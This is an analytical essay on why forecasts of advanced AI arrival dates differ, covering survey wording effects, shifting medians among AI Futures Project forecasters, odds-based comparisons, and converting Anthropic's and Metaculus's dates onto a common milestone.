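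Even forecasters in the same research group can assume different conditions. Lifland and colleagues admitted in August that they had not been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Their documentation implied that the forecasts did, but some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. Some of the earlier gap between their medians may therefore have come from different assumptions about governments rather than about AI. They now all assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

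### Changing the wording

The 2023 researcher survey is the best test of how wording affects forecasts because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made the median forecast 69 years later, and asking for a probability instead of a year doubled the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Since FAOL is no harder to reach than HLMI, Adamczewski treats the two as versions of one question. The gap between the 2047 date for HLMI and the 2116 date for FAOL is therefore an inconsistency in the answers rather than a forecast of the time between two stages of automation.

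### Changing the year

In a history of its authors' forecasts, AI Futures lists medians for AGI, which the group now defines as TED-AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 |

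Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier in about four years, which is more than the 20 years between Anthropic's "early 2027" and the survey's date for HLMI. Kokotajlo had made a similar change sooner, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020, so much of the gap between their 2021 forecasts came from when each changed his mind. They may also have influenced each other, and Lifland attributes part of one change to spending time with people who expected early dates.

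The older figures are less reliable. The group inferred Kokotajlo's 2070 date from a 30% chance by 2040. His 2030 date was for a "point of no return" and Lifland's 2060 date was for transformative AI, so some of the movement in their forecasts could come from a change of milestone.

News can also shift forecasts by different amounts depending on how the question is worded. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) 48 years earlier.

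### Years and odds

Gaps between medians can make disagreements look larger than they are, because a small change in probability can move a median by decades where the probability curve is nearly flat. Another method is to take the earlier of two medians and compare the probabilities that the two forecasts give by that date. The 17% figures below are estimates from straight lines drawn between the published points. The Metaculus line starts from zero probability in July 2026.

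| Forecasts compared | Main difference | Years between medians | Chance by the earlier median | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus on weakly general AI and general AI | Milestone | 3.2 | 50% and about 17% | About 5 |
| Researchers on HLMI and FAOL | Wording | 69 | 50% and about 17% | About 5 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland on AC | Forecaster | 2.2 | 50% and about 17% | About 5 |
| Anthropic and Greenblatt on powerful AI | Forecaster | Under 9 | 50% and 6% | About 16 |

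Gaps of 2, 3 and 69 years each correspond to about a fivefold difference in odds. The wording of the survey questions has a large effect, but not 20 times the effect of changing the Metaculus tests. The disagreement between Anthropic and Greenblatt is the largest in the table when measured in odds, though in years it is much smaller than the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

The ratio also depends on the date chosen. For AC, the odds would be much closer at the 10% dates. The calculation still shows why adding up gaps in years from different parts of the debate is misleading.

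### Converting Anthropic's date and the Metaculus date

As Greenblatt reads its website, Anthropic forecast a 50% chance of powerful AI by the end of April 2027. The Metaculus median for general AI is about three and a half years later. The following is a rough estimate of the gap if both forecasts were medians for powerful AI and were made in mid-2026.

1. Replace Anthropic's 2025 date with a newer one. In June 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. The middle of that period, January 2028, can stand in for his median.
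2. Take the Metaculus median for general AI and subtract the time that forecasters allow for robotics and for someone to run or vouch for the tests. Powerful AI requires neither a model car nor an announcement. The whole gap between the two Metaculus questions is 38 months, so 12 and 30 months are plausible low and high guesses.
3. Add the time AI would need to get from passing the general AI tests to outperforming Nobel Prize winners. Alexander gives a 25% chance that a similar step takes less than one year and a 50% chance that it takes less than four.

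The table applies these steps under two sets of assumptions. In one, AI's intellectual progress is fast and robotics causes most of the delay. In the other, the last stage of intellectual progress is slow and robotics causes less of the delay.

| | Fast intellectual progress | Slow intellectual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus median for general AI | November 2030 | November 2030 |
| After subtracting robotics and testing | May 2028 (30 months less) | November 2029 (12 months less) |
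| After adding the step to powerful AI | May 2029 (12 months more) | November 2033 (48 months more) |
| Amodei's date, as of June 2026 | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| Remaining gap | 16 months | 5 years and 10 months |

General AI is harder than powerful AI in one way and much easier in another, so putting both forecasts on the same milestone can move the Metaculus date in either direction. This removes more than half of the original gap if progress is fast, but widens the gap if progress is slow, because the definition of general AI had made the forecasts look closer than they were.

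The Metaculus forecasts for superintelligence imply a date of about January 2030, which favors the smaller result. Powerful AI should arrive by then, so the remaining gap would be at most two years. However, far fewer people forecast superintelligence than general AI, and the two groups may not agree.

Several steps in the conversion are weak. Amodei has never published a median, and removing his condition about scaling laws would probably make his date later and the gap smaller. Alexander's estimate starts from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work, which is harder than passing the Metaculus tests, so the delay after passing those tests may be longer than he estimates. Adding months to a median or subtracting them gives only an approximation, because the delays are uncertain and may depend on one another.

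The starting point is also uncertain. Another comment on the AI Futures Project blog put the Metaculus date at February 2033 on September 4, 2026, which conflicts with the July figure unless the median moved later by more than two years. Using the later date would add 27 months to both results. Neither Amodei's June statement nor the July median reflects METR's November report on Anthropic.

### Why the shares do not add up

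Nobody can say in general how much of the spread comes from definitions and how much from real disagreement, because the expected gap between two milestones varies by forecaster. In January 2026, Kokotajlo expected an AC in late 2029 and TED-AI about a year later. Lifland expected an AC in early 2032, according to the AI Futures Project, and TED-AI almost three years later.

Kokotajlo's date for AC and Lifland's date for TED-AI are about five years apart. The share of this gap that comes from definitions depends on whose forecast is used to measure the time between the two milestones. Kokotajlo puts TED-AI one year after AC, so definitions account for a fifth of the gap and the other four years are disagreement with Lifland. In Lifland's forecast the milestones are about three years apart, which raises the share from definitions to three fifths and leaves about two years of disagreement.

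This happens because the two men disagree about the time between the milestones as well as the date of the first. That time depends on takeoff, the speed at which AI improves once it does most AI research. Mowshowitz expects an SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, so in his view it hardly matters which of the two a forecaster has dated. If AI research runs short of computing power, or of data about other professions, the two milestones could be many years apart, and the choice of definition could change the date by a decade.

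Forecasters are unsure how much time will pass between milestones. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an AC within a year and a 60% chance within three, according to AI Futures. In August 2026 Halstead capped the time from AC to TED-AI at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, giving each of the four options equal probability. Forecasters have no agreed way to convert a date for one milestone into a date for another.

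Earlier dates also tend to come with shorter distances between milestones. In the group's December 2025 model, AI's improvements in research judgment could speed up later improvements. In 17% of all simulations, this effect was at least as strong as in the older *AI 2027* model. The share was 35% among simulations where superhuman coding arrived in 2027. The assumptions that make AI helpful before it can automate coding also make it helpful afterward. Kokotajlo was not sure the pattern would hold in reality, because if the milestones arrive late, companies will have built up far more computing power by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

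A pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) measured how much people disagree about such an acceleration. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting specialists and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Some people who now place the milestones far apart would presumably move them closer together once AI reached the first.

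The conversion between Anthropic and Metaculus has the same problem. Its two results differ by four and a half years mainly because they assume different distances between general and powerful AI. That distance is part of what Amodei and the Metaculus forecasters disagree about, so it would have to be settled before anyone could measure how much they disagree.

### Is the dispute about words or about the world?

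Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions explain "some, but not all" of the disagreement. They list eight definitions of AGI and related terms, and find that much of the apparent dispute comes from mixing up different targets. They also argue that prediction sites tend to give earlier dates than surveys because questions with checkable rules have to be narrower. This explanation fits the weakly general AI question well but the general AI question less well, because the latter's robotics test and the wait for an announcement both push the date later.

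Others put more emphasis on definitions. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by a timeline, from the time until a system with particular abilities exists to the time until everyone is dead. Toby Ord suspects that people with similar probability curves often argue because they are describing different parts of the curve. The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using "AGI" in its technical work and instead dates more precisely defined milestones. Even so, its forecasters' dates for an AC differ by more than two years, so better definitions clarify the disagreement but don't remove it.

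Hastings-Woodhouse's October 2025 article *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* attributes the spread almost entirely to disagreements about the world rather than about definitions. One is whether success on tests carries over to jobs with vague goals and conflicting feedback. Another is whether automated researchers could make much progress without more computing power. A third is whether intelligence is what limits science. Skeptics take coincidences such as Newton and Leibniz independently inventing calculus as a sign that discoveries depend more on the state of a field than on any one genius. If so, a data center full of geniuses might speed up science less than Amodei expects.

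Hastings-Woodhouse also explains why a modest disagreement can produce very different medians. Companies probably can't keep increasing computing power at the present rate after about 2030, so many people expect AGI either before then or much later. A forecaster who gives a 55% chance of AGI by 2030 has a median in the 2020s, while one who gives 45% could have a median in the 2040s.

These are real disagreements, but the article attributes too much to them. It compares Amodei's date for powerful AI, the survey's date for HLMI and a Metaculus date as if all three were forecasts of AGI. Sources can also define the same term differently. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for HLMI from participants in an earlier forecasting survey, 17 years before the AI researchers' date. Its definition of HLMI covers only cognitive tasks, while the researchers'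 definition also includes physical ones. The two groups also differ in expertise and answered at different times, so the published figures can't show how much of the 17-year gap comes from leaving out physical work.

Better information about current AI does not necessarily narrow the spread of forecast dates either, because people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about what those scores will lead to. Epoch AI found that participants who expected HLMI by 2030 had predicted AI's progress in 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later.

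Sarma and colleagues group the substantive disagreements into three questions: whether current methods can reach AGI, how quickly AI's abilities will grow once it helps to build its successors, and how quickly society will change in response. The speed of AI's growth determines how much time separates an AC from TED-AI, and the speed of society's response determines how long transformative AI takes to follow them. So people who disagree about how much definitions matter are partly disagreeing about how quickly AI and society will change.
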